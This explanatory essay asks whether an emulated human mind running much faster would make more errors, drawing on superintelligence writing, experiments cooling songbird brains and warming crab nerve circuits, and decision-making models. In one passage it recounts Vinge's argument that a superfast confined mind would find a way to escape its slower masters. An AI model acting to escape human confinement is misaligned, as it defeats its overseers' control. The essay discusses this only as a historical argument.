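# Would a sped-up human mind make more mistakes?

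## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

A sped-up human mind is a hypothetical mind that thinks the way an ordinary person does, but much faster. Writers on superintelligence, meaning any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains, treat this as the most modest case because it only requires imagining familiar human thought at a higher speed. The usual candidate is an emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain, intended to think as that brain would. Because an emulation is a program, a faster computer could in principle run it faster.

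In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sped-up human mind a speed superintelligence, meaning a system that can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. The online entry *speed superintelligence* refers to a "typical" human mind, which matters here because a typical mind makes typical mistakes. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's figures. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulated mind could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. These figures are roughly right, since a four-hour afternoon at ten thousand times human speed is equivalent to about four and a half years without sleep.

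People who think fast often think badly, so some worry that a mind sped up ten thousand times might jump to conclusions ten thousand times sooner, or make ordinary human mistakes at ten thousand times the usual rate. This worry circulates informally and has no standard published statement. That makes it harder to answer, because it combines several claims that are not all consistent with one another.

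### Counting time and counting mistakes

The speed-up factor, k, is the number of seconds of thinking that a mind does in one second of clock time. An ordinary human has k = 1. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gives the mild example of a mind that can run its steps in sequence at twice the speed of a human brain. It might live through two seconds for each of ours, so k = 2. Even a ten per cent edge would give the faster mind more than an extra month every year. The factor measures the speed of thinking, not of hardware, and a chip may go through a great many cycles for one step of thinking. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* rejects as sloppy any argument that goes straight from a chip's clock rate and a synapse's firing rate to the speed of an AI's thought.

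Subjective time is measured by a mind's own steps, and external time is measured by clocks in the world. Bostrom gives the example of a friend who drops a teacup in front of a mind running at k = 10,000. The cup falls at its normal speed, but the mind completes more steps before it lands, so Bostrom says the fall takes several hours of subjective time. That figure is a little high, since a cup falls a metre in just under half a second, which is about an hour and a quarter of subjective time.

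Whether a sped-up mind makes more mistakes depends on whether we count them per decision or per hour of external time. Suppose a radiologist spends three minutes on each X-ray, reads twenty an hour, and misreads one of them. That is an error rate of 5 per cent per decision, or one error per hour. An emulation of the radiologist running at ten times human speed (k = 10), and still spending three subjective minutes on each X-ray, would read 200 an hour and misread ten. It would make ten times as many errors per hour, but its error rate per decision would still be 5 per cent.

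That emulation does the same steps in less time, spending eighteen seconds of real time on each image, which is three minutes by its own clock. A human radiologist told to finish in eighteen seconds has to skip steps, probably starting with the second look, because neurons can't speed up on request. If twenty images an hour is enough for the hospital, the emulation can instead do more steps in the same time and give each image half an hour of thought. People call all three cases "thinking faster", but only the radiologist who skips steps is hasty in the usual sense.

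The example assumes that every process in the mind speeds up by the same factor, so their order and relative timing do not change. If the emulation's perception ran ten times as fast but its checking only twice as fast, it would no longer be the same reader at a higher speed.

A stopping rule determines when a mind has gathered enough information or thought long enough to commit to an answer. It might be a feeling of confidence, a checklist or a time limit set by a supervisor. Premature inference means settling on a conclusion when waiting or thinking longer would have been worthwhile. A quick conclusion isn't necessarily premature. A radiologist who identifies an obvious fracture in two seconds has no reason to keep looking. But a radiologist who studies an ambiguous shadow for ten minutes, then reaches a conclusion without the follow-up scan that would have settled the matter, has inferred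 prematurely.

Mistakes also differ in whether another attempt would help. Random errors vary from one attempt to the next, so a radiologist might miss a spot that she would have caught on a second look. Systematic errors recur in the same direction however often one tries. If the radiologist wrongly learned that a certain shadow is harmless, she will clear it every time she looks.

### Four claims in one objection

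The objection is appealing largely because of the claim that fast thinking is hasty thinking. People are usually right less often when they answer sooner, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. This applies to an emulation only if the mistakes come from speed itself and not from the steps that a hurried person skips. An emulation at k = 1,000 with one second to answer has nearly seventeen minutes to think. The claim therefore depends on what causes people's mistakes in experiments under time pressure, on whether naturally quick thinkers settle for less evidence than slow ones, and on whether anyone could speed up a brain evenly. An uneven speed-up might shift the stopping rule so that the emulation settles for less evidence.

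Someone may accept all this and still say that a fast mind makes the same errors, only more of them per hour. That is true if the mind uses its speed to make more decisions of the same kind, and ten misread X-rays are worse for a hospital than one. But this argument gives no reason to trust any single answer less, and it conflicts with the claim that a fast mind is hasty and so more likely to get each decision wrong. How much the extra errors matter depends on what the mind does with its extra time and how many mistakes it can catch by checking its work.

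Another argument is that the world cannot supply evidence as fast as a sped-up mind uses it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of astronomers. If they all thought twice as fast and nothing else changed, he writes, one can easily imagine them merely being twice as annoyed about the shortage of telescope time. Waiting is not itself a mistake, but it leads to mistakes if the mind decides when to stop by subjective time. A mind at k = 1,000 would then lose patience after what feels like a month but is only forty-three minutes in the laboratory. The claim therefore depends on how a fast mind handles delay and how much it needs slow experiments. The need for experiments is disputed. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* argues that harder thinking can often replace a test.

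The remaining claim is that speed leaves human biases untouched. Sotala's survey lists greater serial speed among the hardware advantages of a digital mind, and faulty heuristics and human-centred biases among the handicaps of the human one. A faithful emulation of a person would gain the hardware advantages and, at least at first, keep the handicaps. That seems right, but leaving biases untouched also means not making them worse. It is still unclear whether a biased mind with much more time would find and correct for its own biases. That depends on which kinds of mistake longer thought can fix. If it fixes only random errors, a fast mind could check its work a thousand times and still make the mistakes its biases cause.

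### From Vinge's dog to speed superintelligence

Doubts about how much speed alone can achieve are older than Bostrom's term. Vinge (1993) reached them in *Technological Singularity* through an argument about escape from confinement. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely use their results. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked readers to imagine being locked in at home, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Each of those years would last about half a minute for the masters.

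Vinge called fast thinking of this kind "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than a higher clock speed. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast and asked: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The expected answer is no, and if speed cannot raise a dog to the human level, perhaps it cannot raise a human to whatever level lies above. The argument is about the thoughts that a given kind of mind never reaches, and it has little to do with error. A dog could live a thousand years in a day without making mistakes more often than other dogs.

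Vinge does describe one way a long-running mind might go bad, though he is discussing immortality, not speed. He says that after a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a tape loop more than a person. At k = 1,000,000, a mind would experience three thousand years in about twenty-six hours. If Vinge is right, a very fast mind would soon start repeating itself, which is a different problem from jumping to conclusions.

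Mistakes became part of the discussion in October 1997 on the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether enough speed alone would turn a human brain, or a dog's, into a superintelligence. His answer drew on the theory of computation. With enough scrap paper, time and patience, a person of normal intelligence can act as a universal Turing machine, which means carrying out by hand any procedure that a computer can. A fast enough person with the right program could therefore produce superintelligent results. Bostrom guessed that the program might be short enough to memorise.

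The message then gives a recipe that requires twenty poodles. The dogs learn the basic operations of a Turing machine, with coloured lights as input and paw pushes as output, and an enormous computer takes over running their brains. The recipe uses twenty dogs because any one dog will eventually get bored and start making mistakes, but they won't all get bored at the same moment. The majority answer becomes the output, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock.

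Bostrom meant this as fun, but voting is a sound way to reduce random error. If each dog errs on one step in ten, independently of the others, then ten or more of the twenty err on the same step about seven times in a million. A program with a billion steps would still go wrong about seven thousand times, so it would need more dogs. Voting is useless against systematic error. If the trainer had taught all twenty dogs the wrong paw for green, they would all make the same mistake. Neither result depends on speed. If a dog gets bored after a certain number of steps, it gets bored after the same number at any k, so its error rate per decision doesn't change.

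The main exchange was over in a day. The programmer Hal Finney (1997) replied within the hour that the recipe assumed the hard part, the superintelligent program, and that the resulting intelligence would not belong to the dogs anyway. He was more interested in whether someone granted a million-fold speed-up by a genie would be a superintelligence just by using their native reasoning powers. In June 1996, list members had argued over whether an average person could ever reach a genius's insights, given enough time. Finney had said that such a person would never come up with general relativity, however long and hard they thought.

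Finney had also proposed giving an average person some hard problems from the Mensa tests and unlimited time to solve them. The stated worry was that cheating might be hard to prevent. The test is clever because it needs no emulation. On a puzzle that requires no new evidence, an ordinary person with no deadline can stand in for a fast mind with a tight one, apart from the effects of fatigue and forgetting. If the person solves a problem only after a long time, the difficulty was that it needed more steps of thought. Failures that persist despite unlimited time have some other cause, which research on reasoning without time limits can help identify.

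That evening Yudkowsky (1997) replied that the answer depends on the definition of intelligence. A sped-up brain qualifies if the word means raw computing power, but not if it means "smartness" in the sense he had used in an earlier essay. The next morning Anders Sandberg (1997) drew a similar distinction that is more directly relevant to mistakes. He defined qualitative intelligence as the ability to come up with good solutions, and "quantitative intelligence" as the ability to solve many problems in a given period. Speeding up a mind increases only the quantitative kind, so the uploaded dog remains a dog even if it lives for millennia.

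In terms of error, Sandberg's view is that a sped-up mind makes more decisions with the same error rate per decision. That follows if the mind gives each problem the same subjective time as before. If it instead uses all the extra time on a single problem, it may find a better solution than it would have in the ordinary time. Speed would then improve the quality of its decisions as well as increase their quantity, at least on problems where longer thought helps. Finney's test was meant to probe the empirical question of how often longer thought helps.

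Bostrom (1997) closed the exchange that afternoon by conceding that only the whole system, and no individual dog, would be superintelligent. Bostrom answered yes to Finney's genie question, with conditions. The person would need enough motivation and would first have to learn a "universal intelligence algorithm". Bostrom also set aside the problem of sensory contact with such a slow world, which would probably drive the person mad within a second. This does not quite answer Finney's question, which was about native reasoning powers. Someone who executes an algorithm learned from others is closer to a very fast poodle than to a person relying on those powers.

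The distinction then became established in the literature. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, a draft answer for a list of common questions, described weak superintelligence as a human-like brain at a higher clock rate, which at a thousand times the biological rate could think a thousand times more thoughts in a given time. He did not say whether those thoughts would be better or worse. In September 1998, in a discussion on the same list that included Finney (1998), Vinge agreed that uploads with a faster clock would look superhuman from outside but "would not become much greater within themselves".

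By 2014 Bostrom had replaced the division into weak and strong superintelligence with one into speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, explains the idea with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* still separates speed from quality, treating minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours as one item and any gain in the quality of their thinking as another.

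None of this concerns haste. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, which has a section on the returns to speed, considers two objections to the idea that fast thinking would give an AI a large advantage: the first advanced AI might already use so much of the available computing power that nobody could easily speed it up, and fast thought might be useless without fast sensors and hands. The closest match to the informal worry is perhaps a remark in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay about a fictional room in which a year passes for every day outside. The essay argues that researchers shut in such a room would easily pursue dead ends and make small but fatal mistakes. It attributes this to the lack of colleagues to talk to, but an emulation with an internet connection would not have to work alone.

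## Can a brain be sped up without changing how it works?

The claim that a fast mind is no hastier than a slow one depends on every process speeding up by the same factor. If only some processes speed up, signals arrive in a different order, and the resulting mind might be hastier than the original or not work at all.

Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, and suppose it changes at a rate f(x, u), which depends on the current state x and the sensory input u. A brain that goes through the same states k times as fast has the state y(t) = x(kt), and by the chain rule its rate of change is k·f(y(t), u(kt)). Speeding up a brain without changing how it works therefore requires multiplying every rate inside it by k and delivering its sensory input k times as fast.

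The delays between neurons have to shrink too. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, conduct at 75 metres per second or less, so a signal takes at least two milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. If the neurons ran a hundred times faster but the axons did not, that delay would become at least 200 milliseconds of subjective time. A brain region that waited a fixed number of its own steps before acting would then act before signals from distant regions arrived.

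### Cooling songbirds

Nobody has sped up a human brain evenly. But neurons run faster when warm and slower when cold, so biologists can change the pace of a small circuit and see how its output changes.

Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, looked for the part of the zebra finch's brain that sets the pace of its song. The finch repeats a phrase lasting half a second to a second, made up of syllables of about a tenth of a second each. A forebrain region called HVC sends commands to another region, RA, which drives the neurons that control the vocal organ. Long and Fee fitted ten finches with small devices that cooled HVC, and every bird's phrase became 17 to 45 per cent longer.

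The song slowed almost evenly. Each degree of cooling stretched the fine structure within syllables by 2.9 per cent, the interval between the starts of syllables by 3.1 per cent, and the interval between phrases by 3.2 per cent. The silent gaps stretched slightly more than the syllables. The sounds hardly changed, so the bird sang nearly the same song, only more slowly. *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo* found that a finch's brain temperature varies with the time of day and whether it has company, and that the song speeds up by about 3 per cent for each degree of warming.

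After correcting for slight cooling of HVC, Long and Fee found that cooling RA by as much as ten degrees had no detectable effect on the song's timing. Yet in anaesthetised birds, the same cooling cut the spontaneous firing rate of RA's neurons by a factor of 2.5. RA apparently follows HVC's timing, so its own speed has little effect on the song.

In four birds, Long and Fee cooled only the left or right half of HVC. If the halves had run independently after the start of each phrase, they would have drifted more than a syllable apart by the end and spoiled the song. Instead the birds sang normal sounds at an intermediate pace, but some parts stretched a lot and others not at all. Long and Fee suggest that control passes between the halves and that feedback brings them back into step at each syllable. A brain can evidently tolerate some difference in speed between its parts, but its timing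 changes.

When the unevenness grows, a canary's syllables can break apart. In *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway*, researchers cooled HVC in seven males. Cooling by up to five degrees stretched the syllables, as it did in the finches, but further cooling broke many of the complex syllables into shorter pieces. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* reproduces this breakage in a simulation where HVC is one part of a loop. In the simulation, cooling makes the bursts of activity in HVC last longer and start slightly late, and the long syllables break even though the wiring and the starting signals stay the same.

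### Warming crabs

The crab *Cancer borealis* may experience temperatures from 8 to 24 °C within a single summer day, and its stomach has to keep working throughout. The pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a repeating sequence, helps the stomach filter food. In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) removed the part of the nervous system that produces this rhythm from seven crabs and warmed it in a dish from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles a second, but each group still started and stopped firing at virtually the same points, or phases, in the cycle.

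That looks like an even speed-up with k at about 4, but the underlying processes did not speed up evenly. For every ten degrees, one potassium current switched on three times as fast and switched off 3.8 times as fast. Over the full sixteen degrees, those figures imply roughly sixfold and eightfold increases, while the rhythm sped up fourfold. Tang and colleagues think the phases held because processes with opposite effects increased together. This potassium current delays a neuron's firing after another neuron has inhibited it, while a second current hastens that firing. *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response* (Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the second current was blocked, some of the phases drifted as the temperature rose, and the rhythm sped up less.

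Such a balance isn't automatic. In the 2010 study, Tang and colleagues also simulated 1,270 model neurons with currents of different strengths, and changed the rate at which every channel opened and closed by the same factor. Only 60.5 per cent of the models fired in bursts across the whole temperature range and got steadily faster with warmth. The speed-up was uneven because the strengths of the currents, which also determine how quickly a cell's voltage changes, stayed fixed. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes a model of the whole circuit with 31 current strengths and 24 temperature sensitivities to set. Some combinations keep the circuit working as it warms, but finding one at random is virtually impossible, so the researchers used an optimisation program.

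The crab's solution also has limits. Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, kept 32 crabs at 7, 11 or 19 °C for at least three weeks and then warmed their circuits to as much as 31 °C. Above 23 °C, many of the rhythms became irregular or stopped. In one circuit at 27 °C, a neuron fell silent for long stretches while the others kept firing, and at 31 °C the whole rhythm failed. Cooling restored a failed rhythm, and reheating the circuit to 31 °C produced a very similar failure, so permanent heat damage was not the cause. The paper's explanation is that the rate of each process rises exponentially with temperature, so small differences in temperature sensitivity grow until opposing processes no longer match.

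Crabs that behaved alike at ordinary temperatures failed at different points and in different ways when heated. So if someone sped up living brains by physical means, success at a modest speed would not guarantee success at a higher one, and a method that suited one brain might ruin another. Speeding up only part of a nervous system makes failure more likely. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* reports that heating the crab's stomach circuit alone, without the nerve centres that control it, made a related rhythm much less robust.

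The circuit behind a crab's stomach rhythm doesn't weigh evidence or reach conclusions, so it cannot directly show whether a faster thinker would make more mistakes. The speed-ups are also tiny compared with the thousandfold or millionfold ones in the thought experiment. And crabs may tolerate changes in pace unusually well. As Robinson (2010) points out in *Firing Hot, Firing Cold*, mammals hold their internal organs at a constant temperature, so evolution has had less reason to make a human brain tolerant of such changes. Even if human thought sped up with warmth as much as finch song does, a dangerous fever of 41 °C would make it only about 12 per cent faster. The crabs do show that a real neural circuit can run several times faster with its order intact, provided that many rates stay in balance.

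### Why a simulation is different

An emulation can get that balance by construction, because time inside a simulation is just another variable in the program. The program takes the state of the simulated brain, works out how it would change over a short interval Δt, and stores the new state:

x(t + Δt) ≈ x(t) + f(x(t), u(t))·Δt

A computer can simulate a brain by repeatedly calculating its state a short interval later. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, guesses that intervals of about a millisecond would be short enough, except perhaps for a few special tasks such as locating sounds with two ears. With millisecond intervals, a computer that completes a thousand steps per second runs the brain at normal speed (k = 1), and one that completes a million runs it a thousand times faster (k = 1,000).

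The formula doesn't include real-world time. Given the same starting state, inputs and random numbers, a fast computer produces the same sequence of states as a slow one, much as an unchanged AI model gives the same answers sooner on a faster chip. A two-millisecond delay along an axon takes two one-millisecond steps at any speedup k. If one part of the computer is slow, a properly written program finishes the current step before it begins the next, so the delay lowers k for the whole brain without changing the order of events. A programmer could speed up a simulated brain unevenly by altering some of the rates in the update rule f, but that would change how the mind works.

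The biologist PZ Myers rejected the idea in a blog post, *and everyone gets a robot pony* (Myers, 2012). Myers mainly argued that nobody can preserve and scan a brain in enough detail to emulate it, a serious objection but a separate one from speed. Myers also asked how anyone could make the computations faster "without disrupting the interactions between all of the subunits". Neurons tire, strengthen their connections according to timing, and in some cases respond to phase differences between their inputs.

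This argument is good for a living brain, and the crab evidence supports it, but it seems to be wrong for a simulation. A commenter, Andrew G., replied that the interactions are part of the simulation, and that holding a simulation to real time is harder than letting it run as fast as the computer allows. Fatigue and timing are part of f, along with everything else. In the same thread, a reader raised an early version of the worry about fast mistakes, asking whether an uploaded human brain wouldn't simply mess up even faster.

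### Senses, body and company

Myers answered Andrew G. with a better objection, that a brain depends on hormones, a body and an environment. Myers wrote that without a vastly accelerated model of the universe to go with it, the brain would be "running very fast in a sensory deprivation tank". This objection concerns the input u, which must also arrive k times as fast for the speed-up to be even.

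Ordinary equipment can't supply sensory input fast enough for a sped-up brain. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom argued that a brain-like system needs rich sensory input, and that video cameras, microphones, touch sensors and robot limbs could easily provide it. They could at k = 1, but at k = 1,000 a camera taking sixty pictures a second would deliver one every seventeen subjective seconds, and a word that takes half a second to say would last more than eight minutes. Bostrom expected a person sped up a millionfold to go mad in a second, which would be eleven and a half days of subjective time. His prediction is therefore about something like solitary confinement, which is bad for people at any speed.

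Another commenter, Marcus Ranum, who had helped move an operating system to faster hardware in the early 1980s, described how mismatched timing can break a computer. If such a system is designed for a disk that will be ready after a certain number of ticks, and that number suddenly changes a hundredfold, the system can miss the disk's signal. Ranum suspected that human brains rely on many similar assumptions about timing, such as how long a muscle takes to move after receiving a command. A fast brain attached to a slow body would violate those assumptions.

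The usual reply is to also simulate the body and its surroundings, at the same k, so that a simulated muscle moves after the expected number of steps. Andrew G. argued that this adds little difficulty for anyone who can simulate a brain, because a body has fewer connections and classical mechanics is enough to simulate a world that would keep a person sane. An emulation could have other emulations running at the same speed for company, and could slow down to k = 1 to talk to ordinary people.

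This seems to answer the objection for sanity and normal functioning, but it doesn't give the mind faster access to facts about the real world. Andrew G. made an exception for an emulation that wants a simulated physics laboratory. That laboratory would need more than classical mechanics, and its experiments could still reveal only the consequences of the physics programmed into it.

### Why transistor speed is not thinking speed

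A common shortcut for estimating how large k could be is to compare the speeds of components. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's figures, in which computer components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and signals travel about two million times faster in a computer than in a brain. These ratios alone don't show that an emulation would think millions of times faster than a person.

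*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* rejects inferring an AI's thinking speed from its chip's clock speed, using the A100 as an example. This AI chip's clock ticks about 1.4 billion times a second. Multiplying two matrices, the main operation in a language model, takes the chip at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than six thousand ticks, and about 100 microseconds when the chip is used efficiently. A typical model has to do about 200 of these multiplications in sequence to produce one token, a word or piece of a word. At 100 microseconds each, that takes 20 milliseconds, or 50 tokens a second. The chip can serve many users at once, but it has to finish each user's current token before starting that user's next one.

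The same reasoning applies to an emulation. If every simulated millisecond required just one 100-microsecond operation, the speedup k could not exceed 10, however fast the transistors switched. Adding more chips would not raise that limit unless they shortened the operation.

The amount of computation a brain requires also limits how much it can be sped up. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons by their synapses and firing rates to estimate that each second of human brain activity takes about 10¹⁷ operations. The roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate, based on the retina, is only 10¹⁴. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ useful operations a second could therefore run a brain at k = 10 on the first estimate and k = 10,000 on the second.

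Purpose-built hardware might still reach very high speeds. In the comments on the clock-speed post, an engineer who works on AI chips estimated that a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection could run a network about a million times faster than a brain. For a language model with 175 billion connections, the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, a newer AI chip. The post's author objected that the time signals take to cross a brain-sized version would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer proposed dividing the work among thousands of chips connected by optical links.

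Even optical links can't carry signals faster than light. Sandberg (2018) observes that computing power appears to be far from any fundamental limit, whereas communication has already reached its maximum speed. At a speed-up of k = 1,000,000, a signal that takes two milliseconds to cross a living brain has to arrive within two billionths of a second. Light travels about 60 centimetres in that time. If the signal had further to go, the program would have to wait for it, and the whole mind would run more slowly.

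## Does the same mind make more mistakes when it runs faster?

An evenly sped-up emulation gives the same answers as the original brain, right or wrong, as long as its inputs speed up with it. But a mind that deals with the ordinary world gets its evidence, deadlines and rewards at the world's pace. Its error rate then depends on its rule for when to stop thinking, and mathematical models of decision-making can show how.

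### A model of a two-way choice

Psychologists often study choices between two answers, such as whether a cloud of dots on a screen is moving left or right. Most of the dots move at random, so the viewer has to watch for a while and average out the noise. The usual account of what happens in the meantime is the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff brought into psychology in 1978. In this model, a mind keeps a running total, x, of the evidence for the right answer minus the evidence for the wrong one. The total starts at zero, and over a short time dt it changes by

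dx = v·dt + s·dW

The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up, dW is random noise, and s is the strength of that noise. The mind stops and answers when the total reaches either +a, which gives the right answer, or −a, which gives the wrong one. If the threshold a is low, a short run of misleading noise can produce a wrong answer.

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the error rate and the mean decision time:

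error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v)·tanh(va/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. If v, s and a all equal 1, the mind errs 11.9 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average. Doubling the threshold cuts the error rate to 1.8 per cent but raises the average time to 1.93 seconds, an example of the speed–accuracy trade-off.

Evidence from both behaviour and the brain gives the model some support. It reproduces people's long tail of slow responses in these tasks. In monkeys judging moving dots, certain neurons that help to direct the gaze become steadily more active as the animal watches. Bogacz and colleagues note that the moment when these neurons' firing rate reaches a fixed level predicts the response.

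If the whole mind speeds up evenly by a factor of k, each external second contains k seconds of accumulation, so the drift v becomes kv. The noise at one moment is independent of the noise at the next, and the variances of independent quantities add, so s² becomes ks². The threshold a doesn't change, because it is an amount of evidence and not a rate. The exponent in the error formula becomes 2(kv)a/(ks²), where k cancels, so the error rate stays the same. The mean decision time becomes (a/(kv))·tanh(va/s²), which is the old time divided by k. At k = 1,000, the mind in the example decides in 0.76 milliseconds and still errs 11.9 per cent of the time.

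*Cognitive Miracles*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, states the common view that any broadly inferential process must trade speed against accuracy, other things being equal. A faster computer changes one of those other things, the speed of the hardware.

The cancellation fails if the speed-up increases the drift and the variance of the noise by different factors. For example, if the drift doubles and the variance quadruples while the decision threshold stays the same, the error rate rises from 11.9 to 26.9 per cent and the mean decision time falls from 0.76 to 0.23 seconds.

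A more brain-like version of the model has two groups of neurons, one for each answer. Each group collects evidence and inhibits the other, and its activity decays over time. The model works best when inhibition and decay are equally strong. Bogacz and colleagues simulated making one 15 per cent stronger and the other 15 per cent weaker. With the drift and noise they used, their formula implies that a mind made to answer at a set time will err at least 3.7 per cent of the time, however late that time is. If inhibition and decay were balanced, the error rate would fall towards zero as the mind was given longer to answer. A modest mismatch in speeds could therefore cause mistakes that more thinking time would not prevent.

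### When evidence arrives at the world's pace

The cancellation also fails if the evidence comes from outside the mind. Imagine two jars of red and white beads, one 60 per cent red and the other 60 per cent white. Somebody picks a jar at random and draws one bead from it every second, replacing it each time, and the mind has to say which jar it is. Psychologists use this set-up, called the beads task, to study how much evidence people want before they decide.

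Each red bead multiplies the odds that the jar is the mostly red one by 60/40, or 1.5, and each white bead divides them by 1.5. The odds depend only on the lead of one colour over the other, so 20 red and 12 white give the same odds as eight red and no white. A mind that waits for a lead of eight answers with odds of about 26 to 1 in its favour and is wrong 3.8 per cent of the time.

This rule is the drift-diffusion model in separate steps, with a lead of eight as the threshold. Barnard and Wald independently developed the general method during the Second World War. No other method reaches the same error rate with fewer samples on average. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) uses a formula from probability theory that gives an average wait of 37 beads. The wait is 37 seconds and the error rate 3.8 per cent at every k, because the mind's speed doesn't affect the beads, though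 at k = 1,000 the wait feels like ten hours.

Suppose instead that the mind gives itself 25 seconds by its own clock and then names the colour it has seen more often. At k = 1 it sees 25 beads, at k = 5 it sees five, and at k = 25 it sees one. The table assumes that a new jar is ready as soon as the mind has answered.

| Stopping rule | Beads seen | Wrong per decision | Decisions per hour | Wrong per hour |
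|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of eight, any k | 37 on average | 3.8% | 97 | 4 |
| 25 subjective seconds, k = 1 | 25 | 15% | 144 | 22 |
| 25 subjective seconds, k = 5 | 5 | 32% | 720 | 229 |
| 25 subjective seconds, k = 25 | 1 | 40% | 3,600 | 1,440 |

At k = 1,000 the mind would answer before the first bead appeared and be wrong half the time. The objection is strongest here, because the fast mind does jump to conclusions. Its errors per hour rise faster than k because it makes more decisions and gets a larger share of them wrong.

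Waiting for a lead of eight avoids both problems. Even the number of errors per hour stays the same, because the mind has to wait for enough beads before it can decide. A fast mind would therefore make ordinary mistakes at k times the ordinary hourly rate only if the supply of questions and evidence also grew with k.

It would be hard to tell in advance whether a person waits for enough time or for enough evidence. At k = 1, 25 seconds always brings 25 beads, so the two habits look much alike, but they lead to different behaviour when the mind is sped up. Someone might also follow a mixture, such as waiting for a lead of eight but giving up after an hour. At k = 1 that limit almost never matters, because an hour brings 3,600 beads. At k = 1,000 an hour of subjective time is 3.6 seconds, in which only three beads appear. A lead of eight is then impossible, so the time limit decides every case,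 and a mind that goes with the majority of three beads errs 35 per cent of the time.

The harm from impatience also depends on how informative each piece of evidence is. *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* (Pytlik, Soll and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional jars as having an 85:15 mixture. With those jars, two beads of the same colour leave only a 3 per cent chance of choosing the wrong jar, so stopping after two does little harm. Premature inference is a serious danger mainly when each observation is weak evidence and the next one is slow to arrive.

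### When thinking is the bottleneck

In many problems, such as choosing a chess move or checking a calculation, all the evidence is available from the start and the difficulty is working out what follows from it. Hong and Stauffer (2023), in *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, trained two monkeys on a small problem of this kind. Five pictures appeared on a touchscreen, each worth a known amount of juice. The monkey had five seconds to pick a combination worth as much as possible without going over 0.8 millilitres. If it went over, it got nothing.

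The monkeys did worse on problems that needed more computation. They also took longer to make their first choice when their solution matched a method that compares combinations of items than when it matched one that takes the best items one at a time. Everything they needed was on the screen from the start, so they probably spent the extra time on more steps of thought. A monkey sped up evenly at k = 100 would have more than eight subjective minutes to do what the original did in five seconds.

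When an outside clock sets the deadline, the drift-diffusion model gives an error rate of Φ(−(v/s)√T). Here T is the time allowed, v is the average rate at which evidence builds up, s is the size of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. If the noise comes from the mind's own processing, a mind running k times faster does k times as many steps before the deadline, so kT replaces T and the error rate falls. With v, s and T all equal to 1, the error rate is 16 per cent at k = 1, 2.3 per cent at k = 4 and 0.13 per cent at k = 9.

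Often there is no deadline, only a cost to delay. Suppose that a mind's error starts at b and shrinks to b·rⁿ after n steps of thought, with r between 0 and 1. Suppose also that delay costs c per step at ordinary speed, and therefore c/k per step at speed k. The total cost of an answer is

b·rⁿ + (c/k)·n

The mind should stop when another step would remove less error than it costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives the error that remains at that point:

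b·rⁿ = c / (k·ln(1/r))

The remaining error is inversely proportional to k. For example, let the estimate start 100 units off, let each step remove a tenth of the remaining error, and let the delay from one step at ordinary speed be as bad as one unit of error (b = 100, r = 0.9, c = 1). At k = 1, it is best to stop after about 22 steps, with an error of 9.5. At k = 100, it is best to stop after about 66 steps, with an error of 0.095. The faster mind thinks about three times as long by its own clock, but it answers in about a thirty-fourth of the external time, with a hundredth of the error.

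Bogacz and colleagues reach a similar result for two-way choices. They work out which threshold earns the most correct answers per unit of time if a pause of length D follows every answer. Ignoring the time that seeing and responding take, the best threshold satisfies

exp(2va/s²) − 1 = 2(v/s)²·(D − a/v)

When a pause follows every answer, a longer pause makes guessing less worthwhile, so the best threshold is higher. A pause of length D lasts kD for a mind running at speed k. One participant in the study had a signal-to-noise ratio, (v/s)², of about 9.1. With a one-second pause, the best threshold for that person gives an error rate of 5.7 per cent. At k = 1,000, the same pause lasts nearly seventeen subjective minutes, and the best threshold gives an error rate of about one in 18,000. To reach that rate, the mind needs to think only four times as long about each choice, by its own clock.

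Vul and colleagues start from the observation that people often answer as if they had imagined only one or a few possibilities, each coming to mind in proportion to its probability. A driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel might picture the traffic once and take whichever route looked better. This may be sensible if imagining each scene takes time that the driver could spend on something else.

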